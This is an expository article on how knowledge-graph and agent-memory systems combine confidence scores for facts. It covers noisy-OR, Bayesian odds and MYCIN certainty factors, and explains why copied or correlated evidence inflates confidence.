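# Multiplying confidence across pieces of evidence in knowledge-graph fact stores, and what happens when the evidence is not independent

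## The two multiplication rules and the conditions they need

A knowledge graph is a database that stores information as short statements. Most are triples, which link a subject to an object through a relation, as in (Ada Lovelace, born in, London). Here, a *fact* means any stored statement, whether or not it is true. Many knowledge graphs get their facts from programs that extract statements from web pages and documents. These programs make mistakes, so many stores keep a number between 0 and 1 with each fact, called its *confidence*, and raise it when further observations support the fact.

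A common way to raise confidence in a fact is to multiply together the chances that each observation is wrong and subtract the result from 1. Two observations at 0.7 give a confidence of 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91. This rule requires the observations to fail independently, but in practice websites copy one another and extraction programs make the same mistakes. Language models now also combine reports when they answer from retrieved documents or consult an agent's memory. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) note in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* that several of those texts often come from one source.

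Independence is only one of the conditions. Even if the observations are independent, the result can be far too high or far too low, depending on what the 0.7 measured.

### A fact and its supports

In the invented Lovelace example, three observations back the fact. Each observation is called a *support*. A support's *source* is the document, website, database or person it comes from. Its *extractor* is the program or language model that turned the source's text into a fact. Its *provenance* is the record of both.

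| Support | Source | Extractor | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia | Sentence in an online encyclopedia | Pattern-matching program | 0.7 |
| Museum | Biography on a science museum's website | Language model | 0.7 |
| Forum | Post on a genealogy forum | The same language model | 0.3 |

Multiplying the three chances of error gives a confidence of 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.937.

A stored confidence is a probability only if it is *calibrated*, which means that stated confidence matches frequency, so that nine in ten of all the facts stored at 0.9 are true. An extractor's scores are not guaranteed to be calibrated, so somebody has to check a sample of facts against the truth and count how many are correct.

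*Fusing Data with Correlations* (Pochampally, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2014) gives an example of such a count, using five extractors and the Wikipedia page for Barack Obama. One extractor produced seven triples, of which four were correct. (One of the wrong triples recorded a death in 1982, taken from a sentence about Obama's father.) The extractor's *precision*, the chance that a triple is true given that the extractor produced it, is therefore 4/7, or 0.57. There were six true triples in all, so its *recall*, the chance that the extractor produces a triple given that the triple is true, is 4/6, or 0.67. Either number could end up in a column headed "confidence", and much of the trouble described below comes from confusing these two kinds of number.

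### One minus the product

The recipe has a name, the *noisy-OR rule*, and a short derivation. Suppose each support is a link that either holds or fails, and that a link which holds is enough to establish the fact. Then the fact goes unsupported only if every link fails. If the links fail independently, the chance that they all fail is the product of their separate chances, and so

combined confidence = 1 − (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂) … (1 − cₙ),

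where c₁ to cₙ are the confidences of the supports. For two supports this is c₁ + c₂ − c₁c₂.

The name comes from electronics. *A Generalization of the Noisy-Or Model* (Srinivas, 2013) describes an OR gate, a component whose output is on whenever at least one input is on, with an unreliable line in front of each input. Each line has its own probability of failing, and when a line fails, its input has no effect even if it is on. This probability is different from the probability that the output is off.

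Researchers built the noisy-OR model for causes and effects. Henrion (2013), in *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* (work from the 1980s), used it to encode a plant pathologist's knowledge of apple trees. Late pruning, late fertilising or a warm autumn can each make a tree grow late in the season. The pathologist estimated the chance of late growth for all eight combinations of the three causes. Noisy-OR needs four numbers instead of eight, and its results were close to the pathologist's estimates. For late pruning plus a warm autumn, the pathologist estimated 0.9 and the formula gave 0.91.

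Three conditions have to hold for the formula to be exact.

1. Each support is sufficient when it works. If the link holds, the fact is true, whatever the other supports do.
2. The failures are independent. In the medical version in *Counterfactual diagnosis* (2019), the chance that one disease fails to produce a symptom is the same whether or not another disease fails to produce it.
3. Nothing else makes the fact true.

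Modellers know that the last condition rarely holds, and they patch it with a "leak", an extra cause that is always present and stands for everything the model leaves out. Henrion's version takes a base rate p₀ for the effect when none of the listed causes is present. If the expert's figure for each cause already includes that background chance, the rule becomes

1 − (1 − p₀) × the product of (1 − pᵢ)/(1 − p₀).

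With a base rate of 0.1, two causes at 0.7 then give 0.90.

Fact stores fit this picture awkwardly because evidence doesn't cause a fact in the way that pruning makes a tree grow. If anything, Lovelace's birth in London led a museum to report it on its website. For a fact store, noisy-OR computes the chance that at least one support is sound. This equals the chance that the fact is true only if a fact with no sound support is always false.

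Zese (2014), in *Reasoning with Probabilistic Logics*, makes this reading explicit. A knowledge base contains two copies of the statement that Fluffy is a cat, one from a source trusted at 0.4 and one from a source trusted at 0.3. Each copy is independently included or left out, which gives four possible versions of the knowledge base. Three of these versions contain at least one copy and so imply that Fluffy is a cat. Their probabilities add up to 0.12 + 0.28 + 0.18 = 0.58, which is the noisy-OR answer. The remaining version contains no statement about Fluffy, and the calculation treats this as "not a cat". That convention is reasonable for working out what a database implies, but strange for working out whether Fluffy is actually a cat.

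### Multiplying along a chain

Multiplying confidences directly, without the two subtractions from 1, gives the confidence in a claim that depends on every link in a chain. Hooper's *A Calculation of the Credibility of Human Testimony* (1699) compares the two operations. If each reporter conveys 5/6 of certainty, a story that passes from one reporter to the next arrives with 5/6 × 5/6 = 25/36, about 0.69. If two such reporters both attest to the story directly, the shortfall from certainty is 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36, which leaves the listener with 35/36, about 0.97. Hooper likened the chain to discounting money. At 6 per cent interest, a sum payable in twelve years is worth about half today, and a story that loses credibility at that rate with each retelling has a confidence of about one half after twelve retellings.

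The product of the confidences is right when every step has to succeed. *Representing uncertainty in rule-based systems*, a textbook chapter on expert systems, gives the example of a car battery. The rule is that if the fault is electrical and the battery is old, the battery is dead, and it has strength 0.9. If the confidence is 0.7 that the fault is electrical and 0.8 that the battery is old, the confidence that the battery is dead is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.504.

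A single fact store can use both operations. The museum support holds only if the museum is right and the language model interpreted the page correctly, so the support's score of 0.7 may be a product, such as 0.8 × 0.875. Multiplying along the chain lowers each support's score, while combining the supports with noisy-OR raises the fact's score.

The chain rule leaves out cases where two mistakes cancel. Prevost and Lhuilier observe in *Mémoire sur l'application du Calcul des probabilités la valeur du témoignage* (1797) that on a yes-or-no question, a lie about a lie gives the true answer. Two steps at 0.7 then give 0.58, which is 0.49 for two truths plus 0.09 for two lies. A birthplace has thousands of possible wrong answers, so two errors are so unlikely to produce the right one that 0.49 is close enough.

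### Which failures to multiply

Confusion about what it means for a support to be false has followed the noisy-OR rule almost from the start. The encyclopedia support and the museum support both back the claim that Lovelace was born in London. If a support being false means that she was not born there, then "the encyclopedia support is false" and "the museum support is false" describe the same event. If that event has probability 0.3, the probability that both supports are false is also 0.3. Squaring it is a mistake, because an event is independent of itself only if its probability is 0 or 1.

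Prevost and Lhuilier recognized this, writing that arguments for one and the same proposition are "totally in the true, or totally in the false". They traced the error from Jacob Bernoulli through later writers, citing Hooper's essay as one example, and credited the correction to the mathematician Johann Heinrich Lambert.

So the failures whose probabilities are multiplied must be failures of the link between observation and fact, such as the extractor misreading the sentence or the forum poster guessing. These are separate events, since the language model can misread the museum's page while the pattern-matcher reads the encyclopedia correctly. When a link fails, the fact may still be true, because a guess can be correct.

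Lambert's own solution sorts the cases of a testimony into three kinds. With probability v it is true, with probability m it is false, and with probability i it is insignificant, because the witness spoke carelessly about something he hardly knew. Two witnesses who agree cannot be one true and one false, so those combinations drop out. With v + i + m = 1, the credibility of two agreeing witnesses comes to

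(vv′ + vi′ + iv′) / (1 − vm′ − mv′),

where the primes mark the other witness. If no testimony is ever false, only insignificant, this reduces to 1 − ii′, which is noisy-OR. If no testimony is ever insignificant, it reduces to vv′/(vv′ + mm′). For two witnesses with v = 0.7 the results are 0.91 and 0.845. Split the remaining 0.3 into 0.2 insignificant and 0.1 false, and the result is 0.895.

In Lambert's scheme, the 0.09 left over from noisy-OR is the chance that neither witness has told us anything. It measures ignorance, so a store that reports it as the probability of falsehood mislabels it.

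### The odds rule

Lambert's case without insignificant testimony is a special case of the other multiplication rule, and for this one we need odds. The *odds* of a fact are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false: a probability of 0.7 is odds of 7 to 3. The *prior* is the probability before any support arrives. Bayes' theorem in odds form, for a single support, is

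posterior odds = prior odds × P(support | fact true) / P(support | fact false).

The fraction at the end is the *likelihood ratio*. It measures how much more often such a support turns up when the fact is true than when it is false. For several supports the theorem needs the probability that they all turn up together, and this splits into a product if the supports are *conditionally independent*: once it is fixed whether the fact is true, one support tells nothing further about another. Then

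posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ.

This is the *odds rule*, which machine-learning textbooks call naive Bayes.

Two fairly reliable supports for the same fact are not independent in the ordinary sense, because both track the truth. If each gives the right yes-or-no answer 70 per cent of the time, they agree 58 per cent of the time, against 50 for two coin tosses. They are still conditionally independent, because somebody who already knew the answer would learn nothing about one by looking at the other. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (Heckerman, 2013), another paper from the 1980s, stresses that this condition has to hold both given the hypothesis and given its negation. Shared errors concern the second case, independence given that the fact is false.

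Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, works through the simplest case, with a prior of one half and two positive reports that are each 70 per cent accurate. Each report has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, so if they are independent, the odds rise from 1 to (7/3)² = 5.44 and the probability to 0.845. If one report is a copy of the other, the probability should stay at 0.70. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each independent report of a given quality adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, while a verbatim copy adds zero.

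The odds rule also uses sources that do not provide a triple. Pochampally and colleagues multiply in a factor for every source that provides the triple, and another for every source that covers its subject but does not provide it. Two of their five extractors, with precisions of 4/7 and 3/7, produced the false triple about Obama's death. Noisy-OR, which cannot take into account the sources that omit a triple, would give it a probability of 0.76. With a prior of 0.5, the odds rule gives exactly 0.5 from the same two extractors, because their factors, 4/3 and 3/4, cancel. Including the other three extractors lowers the probability to 0.09.

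### One score, several meanings

The odds rule needs likelihood ratios, but a fact store holds scores, so the scores have to be converted. *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn et al., 2016) briefly raises the problem that calling a witness 0.7 reliable could mean either that the claim has probability 0.7 given the witness's report, or that the report has probability 0.7 given that the claim is true.

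Suppose it is the latter and symmetric, so the support backs the fact 70 per cent of the time when the fact is true and 30 per cent of the time when it is false. The likelihood ratio is then 7/3, and the result depends heavily on the prior. Two independent supports of this kind raise a prior of 0.5 to 0.845. With a prior of 0.1, they multiply odds of 1 to 9 by 5.44, which raises the probability to only 0.377. The fact is then still probably false, even though both supports back it and each is right more often than not.

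Suppose instead that 0.7 is the probability of the fact after the support has come in, which is what a precision of 0.7 amounts to. Then the prior is already inside the score and has to come out again. Pochampally and colleagues derive the conversion, which in odds form is

LR = (odds at the score) / (odds at the prior).

A support that lifts a fact from 0.1 to 0.7 moves the odds from 1/9 to 7/3, a factor of 21. Two such supports multiply the prior odds by 441, giving odds of 441/9 = 49, or a probability of 0.98. In *Pooling, Products, and Priors*, Pettigrew and Weisberg reach the same formula as a way to merge two people's opinions without seeing the evidence behind them: multiply the opinions, divide once by the shared prior, and rescale. They require that the two bodies of evidence be independent given each hypothesis and that both people agree on what the evidence would show. Without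 the division, the example above gives 0.845, because the low prior is counted twice.

Another candidate comes from MYCIN, the medical expert system in Heckerman's title. It attached "certainty factors" to its rules and combined two positive ones with x + y − xy, the same formula as noisy-OR. These factors measured a *change* in belief, with 0 for evidence that makes no difference. MYCIN's creators had defined a positive factor as the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes, and a negative one as the share of the belief that it removes. Heckerman showed that, under this definition, the result depends on the order in which conflicting evidence is combined. From a prior of 0.4, a factor of +0.7 followed by one of −0.5 leads to 0.41, and the opposite order leads to 0.76. A repaired version that does not depend on order turns a factor x into a likelihood ratio of (1 + x)/(1 − x),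 which leads back to the odds rule.

The table sets out what two independent, agreeing supports come to under each meaning.

| What the score measures | Prior | Two at 0.7 | Two at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a link holds, with no other route to the fact (noisy-OR) | none | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Symmetric reliability | 0.5 | 0.845 | 0.155 |
| Symmetric reliability | 0.1 | 0.377 | 0.02 |
| Probability of the fact after one support | 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
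| Change in belief, on Heckerman's scale | 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| One step in a chain | none | 0.49 | 0.09 |

The column for 0.3 is more worrying. Noisy-OR can never lower a score, so enough weak supports will push any fact's score towards 1. If 0.3 is the chance that a link holds, this is correct. If it is a symmetric reliability, a support at 0.3 is wrong more often than right, so each one is evidence against the fact. Two such supports should lower the fact's probability from 0.5 to 0.155, but noisy-OR gives 0.51.

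Noisy-OR can also give too low a result when the scores are calibrated probabilities and the prior is low. With two scores of 0.7 and a prior of 0.1, it gives 0.91, while the odds rule gives 0.98. Noisy-OR doesn't account for the evidence that agreement provides: two extractors are unlikely to produce the same wrong birthplace by accident. For two supports with equal, calibrated scores, the rules coincide when the prior is exactly half the score, which is 0.35 for scores of 0.7. At those scores, noisy-OR is too low if fewer than 35 per cent of candidate facts are true and too high if more are.

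Noisy-OR gave 0.937 for the Lovelace entry. If the entry's scores are symmetric reliabilities and the prior is 0.5, the forum post cancels one of the better supports and the result is 0.70. If the scores are calibrated probabilities on a prior of 0.1, the result is 0.995. The three supports are independent in all three calculations. Even so, the people who run the store can't tell whether 0.937 is too high or too low unless they know what their extractors' scores measure.

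## The case for multiplying as if supports were independent

Many stores multiply without checking whether their supports are independent, mostly because multiplying is so cheap. Suppose a fact stands at confidence p and a new support arrives with confidence c. Noisy-OR gives

new confidence = p + c(1 − p),

so the new support removes a share c of the remaining doubt. The store needs only p for this. It can discard the documents, forget how many supports there were and treat the next one in the same way. The order of arrival doesn't matter either, so two machines can each process half of a web crawl and merge their scores afterwards. Nobody has to check facts by hand to set weights. By contrast, a full description of how ten supports depend on one another takes 1,023 probabilities for true facts and another 1,023 for false ones.

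Multiplying also lets weak supports add up, which other simple rules don't. Six forum posts at 0.3 bring a fact to 0.88. If the store kept only the highest score, a thousand such posts would leave the fact at 0.3. If it took the average, the forum post would pull the Lovelace entry down from 0.7 to 0.57.

Assuming independence also gives a value between the two extremes. If two links each have confidence 0.7, the chance that at least one holds could be as low as 0.7, if they always fail together, or as high as 1, if they never do. Noisy-OR gives 0.91. *Representing uncertainty in rule-based systems* calls the lower limit the conservative approach and the upper limit the liberal one, and suggests choosing between the rules case by case. But supports usually err in the same direction, which weakens this argument. In the chapter's example, a dead appliance suggests an electrical problem at 0.5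 and a frayed cord suggests one at 0.6. Noisy-OR gives 0.8, but the right answer is closer to 0.6, because the frayed cord may be the reason the appliance is dead.

### Three routes to one formula

Researchers on quite different problems arrived at this formula, which is part of its appeal.

Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan published MYCIN's certainty factors in 1975. They wanted to be able to add a rule to the knowledge base without revising the others. As Heckerman recounts, they could not derive an exact way of combining factors from their own definition. They adopted x + y − xy as an approximation because it had the properties they wanted, such as giving the same result whatever the order of the evidence. Even then they worried that several pieces of positive evidence pushed the total towards certainty too quickly.

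Adams (1976), in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, worked out what the approximation assumes. If a positive factor c is the share of doubt that evidence e removes, then Bayes' theorem gives

1 − c = P(e | hypothesis false) / P(e).

For two pieces of evidence, the corresponding ratio is P(e₁ and e₂ | hypothesis false) / P(e₁ and e₂). This equals (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂) if the two are independent both among the cases where the hypothesis is false and across all cases. The second condition is hard to meet. For example, two good symptoms of a disease occur together more often than chance because patients with the disease tend to have both. The resulting formula is the same as Henrion's leak formula, with the prior in place of the base rate.

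Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer reached the same formula from a theory of evidence that they developed in the 1960s and 1970s. In this theory, a *simple support function* commits a share s of belief to the fact and leaves the rest uncommitted, neither for the fact nor against it. Dempster's rule combines two such functions by multiplying each share of one by each share of the other. For the encyclopedia and the museum, both at 0.7, the products are:

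- 0.49, where both shares back the fact
- 0.21, where only the encyclopedia's does
- 0.21, where only the museum's does
- 0.09, where both are uncommitted

The first three products add up to 0.91. This is the *degree of support* for Lovelace having been born in London, not the probability that she was. The degree of support for any other birthplace is zero, because no evidence points to one. If a third source supports another birthplace at 0.7, Dempster's rule discards the contradictory products and rescales the rest, which leaves 0.75 for London, 0.17 against and 0.07 uncommitted. A store that keeps a single number per fact can't record all three values.

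The third route is noisy-OR, the model of independent causes from the previous section, which Judea Pearl made popular in the 1980s. It has a clear meaning when the inputs are separate causes, and there is some evidence that it works for relational data. In *Learning Parameters for Relational Probabilistic Models with Noisy-Or Combining Rule* (2009), Natarajan, Tadepalli and colleagues tried to predict which professor advises which student from two kinds of evidence: whether the student was a teaching assistant on the professor's course, and whether the two had written a paper together. Noisy-OR reached an average likelihood of 0.77 to 0.80 on held-out cases, depending on the training method, compared with 0.73 to 0.76 for a weighted average. The weighted average was slightly better on a second task, deciding whether two citations refer to the same work.

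That comparison lends limited support to a fact store that multiplies everything. The researchers learned the parameters from labelled examples and used noisy-OR only between the two kinds of evidence. They averaged over the papers when a student had written several with the same professor.

All three derivations show that the formula follows if supports are independent, but their agreement is not evidence that supports are independent, because each derivation assumes it. Dempster's rule requires distinct bodies of evidence, and Pearl's derivation requires causes to fail independently of one another.

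In Zese's probabilistic logic, the user decides whether supports count as independent by how they write the statements. The method gives each written statement one random variable, however many arguments use it. If a user writes the same statement twice, once for a source trusted at 0.4 and once for a source trusted at 0.3, each copy gets its own variable and the combined probability is 0.58. Zese adds that this is reasonable if the sources can be considered independent. In another of his examples, Kevin owns two cats, Fluffy and Tom. Cats are pets with probability 0.6, and people who own a pet are nature lovers with probability 0.5, so each cat provides an argument with probability 0.3 that Kevin is a nature lover. Noisy-OR over the two arguments would give 0.51, but both rest on the same two uncertain statements, so the correct answer is 0.3, which Zese's method returns.

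### The independence hidden in certainty factors

Shortliffe and Buchanan assumed that a rule's certainty factor stays the same whatever other evidence the system already has. Heckerman calls this property, which lets a rule stand alone, modularity. In the mid-1980s he showed that, for evidence that bears on the hypothesis, modularity amounts to conditional independence given the hypothesis and given its negation. A doctor who wrote MYCIN rules one at a time was therefore making a claim about how symptoms occur together, probably without knowing it.

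The analysis also contains a good argument for multiplying. Heckerman asked which formulas meet the requirements of certainty factors, including modularity and giving the same result in any order. Under these requirements, if the supports aren't conditionally independent, they must all depend on one another in the same way, fixed by the choice of formula. He found that far less attractive than independence. So someone who insists on a simple rule with these properties, and knows nothing specific about the supports, has reason to assume independence.

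Heckerman also showed that MYCIN's formula for positive evidence is exactly right if a certainty factor of c stands for a likelihood ratio of 1/(1 − c). A factor of 0.7 is then a ratio of 3.33, and two of these multiply to 11.1, which converts back to a factor of 0.91. (The previous section's table uses a different scale, chosen because it is easier to analyse.) On this interpretation, the store is in effect applying the odds rule, and 0.91 measures the strength of the evidence. The probability of the fact also depends on the prior, and is 0.92 with a prior of 0.5 but only 0.55 with a prior of 0.1.

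Two of the restrictions that Heckerman derived cause problems for fact stores. The first limits a set of competing hypotheses to two members, but a person's birthplace can have more than two candidates. Suppose Lovelace was born in London, Paris or Rome, and a first document rules out Paris. If she wasn't born in London, only Rome is left, so a second document that mentions Rome becomes more likely to turn up. The two documents are therefore dependent given that "born in London" is false, even if they are independent given each city. The second restriction requires the network of rules to be a tree, with only one path from any piece of evidence to a conclusion. Heckerman (1985), in *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, concluded that the model's assumptions are "rarely true in practical applications".

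Heckerman later judged certainty factors more harshly. MYCIN's creators had wanted to avoid the unreasonable assumptions of naive Bayes, but *The Certainty Factor Model* (2016), a web copy of an article Heckerman wrote in the 1990s, finds that certainty factors sometimes impose even stronger independence assumptions. Shortliffe came to agree with much of this, and in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* he and Heckerman recommend networks that represent the dependence explicitly.

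MYCIN performed as well as human experts in its field, even though it broke several of the restrictions and its doctors had supplied numbers closer to the probability of a disease given a symptom than to a change in belief. Heckerman suggests that the details of the uncertainty may not have mattered much, and cites a sensitivity analysis by Gregory Cooper and William Clancey in which changes to the certainty factors had little effect on MYCIN's performance. The best practical argument for multiplying is that errors in the scores are harmless if the final decision is the same over a wide range of scores. But this insensitivity also makes MYCIN's success weak evidence for the formula, since other numbers would have done about as well.

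### BeliefMem

The rule has a new use in memory for language-model agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks and store what they learn between sessions. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) describes a system called BeliefMem. In the paper's motivating example, an agent's calls to an online service time out a few times. An ordinary memory stores "the service has failed", so the agent stops calling the service and never finds out that it was only busy. BeliefMem instead keeps several possible conclusions, each with a score.

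The system works as follows.

1. After each session, a language model extracts a list of memories and attaches a number to each. The prompt asks for a field named "prob" and gives no instructions on what it should measure.
2. If the conclusion is about something new, BeliefMem stores it with that number, clipped to between 0.7 and 0.9. A conclusion that the model rated at 0.2 starts at 0.7.
3. If the conclusion matches one already stored, BeliefMem merges the two scores with noisy-OR and caps the result at 0.99.
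4. If an observation supports a competing conclusion, BeliefMem cuts the old conclusion's score to 0.25 and archives the previous version.
5. When the agent needs a memory, it sees up to four competing conclusions with their scores.

Suppose a user mentions several times that she lives in Leeds and once that she lives in York, and the model assigns each mention a confidence of 0.7.

| Observation | Score for Leeds | Score for York |
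|---|---|---|
| First mention of Leeds | 0.70 | none |
| Second mention of Leeds | 0.91 | none |
| Third mention of Leeds | 0.973 | none |
| Fourth mention of Leeds | 0.99 (capped from 0.992) | none |
| First mention of York | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Fifth mention of Leeds | 0.775 | 0.25 |

At 0.9 per mention, a score reaches the ceiling by the second mention. But a contradiction resets the score the same way after fifty mentions as after one. If the software follows these rules literally, an observation that supports a single conclusion always ranks that conclusion first. This makes sense for someone's home city, which can change, but much less sense for a birthplace.

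Liao and colleagues tested BeliefMem on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, and on ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household tasks. LoCoMo uses F1, which measures the word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one. With GPT-4o-mini, BeliefMem averaged 42.4 on LoCoMo. The next best system, Mem0, scored 41.0 according to its developers and 35.2 when Liao and colleagues ran it. With GPT-4o, BeliefMem scored 42.9 and Mem0 scored 39.7.

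On ALFWorld, BeliefMem completed 59.9 per cent of tasks with memory built from half of the available examples, and 58.7 per cent with memory built from all of them. ReadAgent, the best competitor, completed 54.0 per cent, and an agent without memory completed 22.4 per cent. The lead over ReadAgent is somewhat fragile, because BeliefMem scored below 54 per cent at three of the six memory sizes tested, and with 274 test episodes the sampling error on each figure is about three percentage points.

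None of this isolates the effect of noisy-OR. The closest test in the paper removed the merging step, which lowered the LoCoMo score from 42.4 to 20.4 and the ALFWorld success rate from 59.9 to 40.8 per cent. But without merging, every observation became a separate entry, so the agent had to search a memory full of duplicates. The experiment shows that an agent's memory should consolidate repeated observations, but not how to calculate the consolidated entry's confidence. Hiding the confidence scores from the agent also lowered the LoCoMo score to 28.5 and the ALFWorld success rate to 51.8 per cent. The confidence scores are therefore useful, though a different formula might have produced scores that were just as useful.

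Liao and colleagues also tested the scores directly. They fed in observations for 211 LoCoMo questions with a single correct conclusion, and that conclusion scored highest in 185 cases (87.68 per cent). Scoring by the raw frequency of the evidence did not reliably identify the correct conclusion. However, a plain count has no reset, so the difference may come from the reset and not from noisy-OR. The reset may also explain why BeliefMem corrected nearly twice as many of 102 deliberately corrupted memories as a system that stores one conclusion at a time.

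Neither the main text nor the appendices compare noisy-OR with another way of combining scores, such as keeping the highest, averaging them or using the odds rule. The experiments also don't vary whether the merged observations come from one original message or from several. The results support a memory that keeps competing conclusions, merges duplicates and shows scores to the agent. They are compatible with noisy-OR being a good choice, but any formula that rises with each support might have done as well.

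Liao and colleagues write that the stored values are "confidence scores used for ranking and updating, not calibrated probabilities". A conclusion scored 0.99 should therefore usually be more likely to be right than its rival scored 0.25, but the score doesn't mean it will be wrong only once in a hundred times.

### Promoting facts into a graph

A combined score matters more once a program compares it with a threshold. zeph_memory's *belief.rs* (2026) is part of an open-source library that builds a knowledge graph for agents. It holds uncertain facts in a waiting area, combines their supports with noisy-OR and marks a fact for promotion into the graph when its score reaches 0.85. The feature is off by default. The library discards supports below 0.3, but successive supports of exactly 0.3 raise the score to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66, 0.76, 0.83 and 0.88, so the library marks the fact for promotion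 after the sixth. One of the library's automated tests checks for this result.

Scores in the waiting area also decay by about 26 per cent over 30 days, and the library applies the decay before each update. Six weak supports on the same day therefore promote a fact, while the same supports arriving once a month never raise its score above 0.63. This is strange if the concern is independence, since six remarks in one afternoon are more likely to share a cause than six spread over half a year. The library records the episode, such as a conversation, that each support came from, but doesn't use that record when it multiplies, so six extractions from one episode count as much as one from each of six episodes.

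Other developers write a formula of their own. Bykampadi, Mokaria and colleagues (2026), in *From Extraction to Governed Memory*, describe a system in which language-model agents extract facts from documents and review them before they enter a graph. It scores each fact as

base confidence × type of evidence × strength of evidence + adjustment.

The type of evidence counts as 1.0 if the text states the fact explicitly, 0.85 if it implies it and 0.7 if the model inferred it. The adjustment comes from an optional comparison with up to 30 facts already in the graph: +0.15 if they support the fact being scored, +0.1 if it refines them, −0.3 if they contradict it and 0 if it is new. An explicit statement with a base confidence of 0.8 and a strength of 0.9 gets 0.72, or 0.87 if existing facts support it.

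These numbers are as much a judgement call as the decision to multiply, and Bykampadi and colleagues tested ways of admitting facts to the graph, not of scoring them. But unlike noisy-OR, their formula adds the same 0.15 bonus for support whether one earlier fact agrees or thirty do, so copies of a single mistake can't push the score towards 1.

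## How supports come to share errors, and how strongly

Two supports share errors when whatever makes one fail tends to make the other fail too. In the Lovelace entry, the same language model read the museum's page and the forum post. If that model tends to confuse where someone lived with where she was born, it may do so on both pages. The chance that both supports fail is then higher than 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, which would be the chance if their errors were independent.

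How far above depends on the *correlation* between the failures, written ρ. It is 0 when the failures are independent and rises as they coincide more often. For two error rates p₁ and p₂, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the identity

chance that both fail = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The probability that two supports both fail can never exceed the smaller of their error rates. If two supports each have a confidence of 0.7 and their failures have a correlation of 0.3, both fail 15 per cent of the time instead of 9, so noisy-OR's 0.91 should be 0.85. Correlation has a larger relative effect when the supports are more reliable. With error rates of 10 and 5 per cent, both supports fail 0.5 per cent of the time if their failures are independent, but 5 per cent of the time if their failures overlap as much as possible.

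### Copied sources and repeated readings

False reports spread easily from one source to the next, and Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues give two examples in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*. In August 2008, an obituary of Steve Jobs, who was alive, went out to thousands of corporate clients. At about the same time, United Airlines' shares fell sharply after a false report that it had filed for a second bankruptcy. The researchers also note that systems that merge probabilistic databases usually treat the databases as independent.

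In one worked example, three sources list the employers of five researchers. The first source is right about all five, the second is right about three, and the third lists the same university for everyone, which is right for two. A majority vote gets four of the five right and ties on the last. Two more sources are then added, both copied from the third, one with an error. The vote now gets three of the five wrong.

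Li, Dong and colleagues (2015), in *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, measured copying on 55 websites with stock data and 38 with flight data, collected in 2011. Eleven of the stock sites took their data from a single company and agreed on 99 per cent of the values they shared, but this did little harm because the data were 92 per cent accurate. The flight sites included five groups with shared data, and the two largest groups were only 71 and 53 per cent accurate. The most common value for a flight was right 86.4 per cent of the time. When Li and colleagues kept only one site from each group, accuracy rose to 92.7 per cent, so the extra copies had caused nearly half of the errors. For stocks, the same step raised accuracy only from 90.8 to 92.3 per cent. The damage from copying depends on how accurate the copied source is.

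Li and colleagues could recognise many of the copiers because the sites said so, displayed a partner's logo or passed queries on to another site. A store that holds only the values has to detect copiers from those values.

A language model that weighs reports directly can also count copies as extra evidence. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* tested this with identical copies of one wire story. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted the story's claim 64 per cent of the time after one copy, 76 per cent after three, 86 per cent after five and 85 per cent after ten. Two locally run models, however, accepted fewer claims after ten copies than after three.

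A store can also create copies when it reads one document several times. The agent library described above counts six extractions from one conversation as six supports. On the web, a program that reads page structure and a program that reads tables can both process the same table. A second reading may catch a random slip in the first, but it can't catch an error in the document. The document is the *evidence root* of every support drawn from it. In an experiment by Bara, sixteen reports descended from one root. Estimates that treated the reports as independent gave ranges that contained the truth 40 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for estimates that accounted for the shared root. The gap closed as the number of roots approached the number of reports.

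### The same mistake on many documents

Supports drawn from websites that never copy from one another can still share errors if the same program reads all the sites. The best evidence comes from a Google project described in *From Data Fusion to Knowledge Fusion* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015), which ran twelve extractors over more than a billion web pages and obtained 1.6 billion distinct triples. About 30 per cent of the triples were true when judged against Freebase, a knowledge graph that people had checked by hand.

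The researchers then looked at 25 false triples to find out what had gone wrong. In eleven, the extractor had misjudged which words made up the triple, for instance by taking part of an album's title for the artist. Another eleven had the wrong entity, as when an extractor matched the Broadway show *Les Misérables* to the novel. Five had the wrong relation, such as a book's author listed as its editor. Some triples had more than one error. Only one of the 25 appeared in the source. The sample is small, but even if the true share of source errors were several times higher, the extractors would still cause most of the mistakes. Counting independent websites therefore doesn't test whether the extractors' errors are independent, which matters more.

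Triples found on more pages, or by more extractors, were usually more likely to be true, with two exceptions. Triples found by nine extractors were much less accurate than those found by eight, which Dong and colleagues attributed mainly to correlated extractors. Accuracy also dropped for triples found in 1,000 to 1,100 sources, mainly because one extractor had made the same mistake on many of them. Noisy-OR would score those triples as practically certain.

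Extractors with different names may also share components. In the Google project, three of the four extractors that read running text used the same framework, and several extractors may have used the same tool to match names to entities. If that tool confuses the show with the novel, every extractor that uses it can produce the same false triple. Pochampally and colleagues add that extractors may apply common rules, so trusting their agreement can reinforce an error.

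Extractors can also be negatively correlated, meaning their outputs overlap less than if they were independent. One extractor may read the summary box on a Wikipedia page while another reads the text, so they seldom find the same triple even when both work well. In the Obama example, one of the five extractors tended to find what three others missed, so a rule that accepted only triples found by at least four extractors rejected many true ones.

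### When a store reads its own output

Suppose a store publishes Lovelace's birthplace with a confidence of 0.7, based only on the encyclopedia. A website copies the entry, an extractor reads the website, and the store adds this as a second support at 0.7, which raises the confidence to 0.91. Another round raises it to 0.973, although the store has gained no new evidence about her birthplace.

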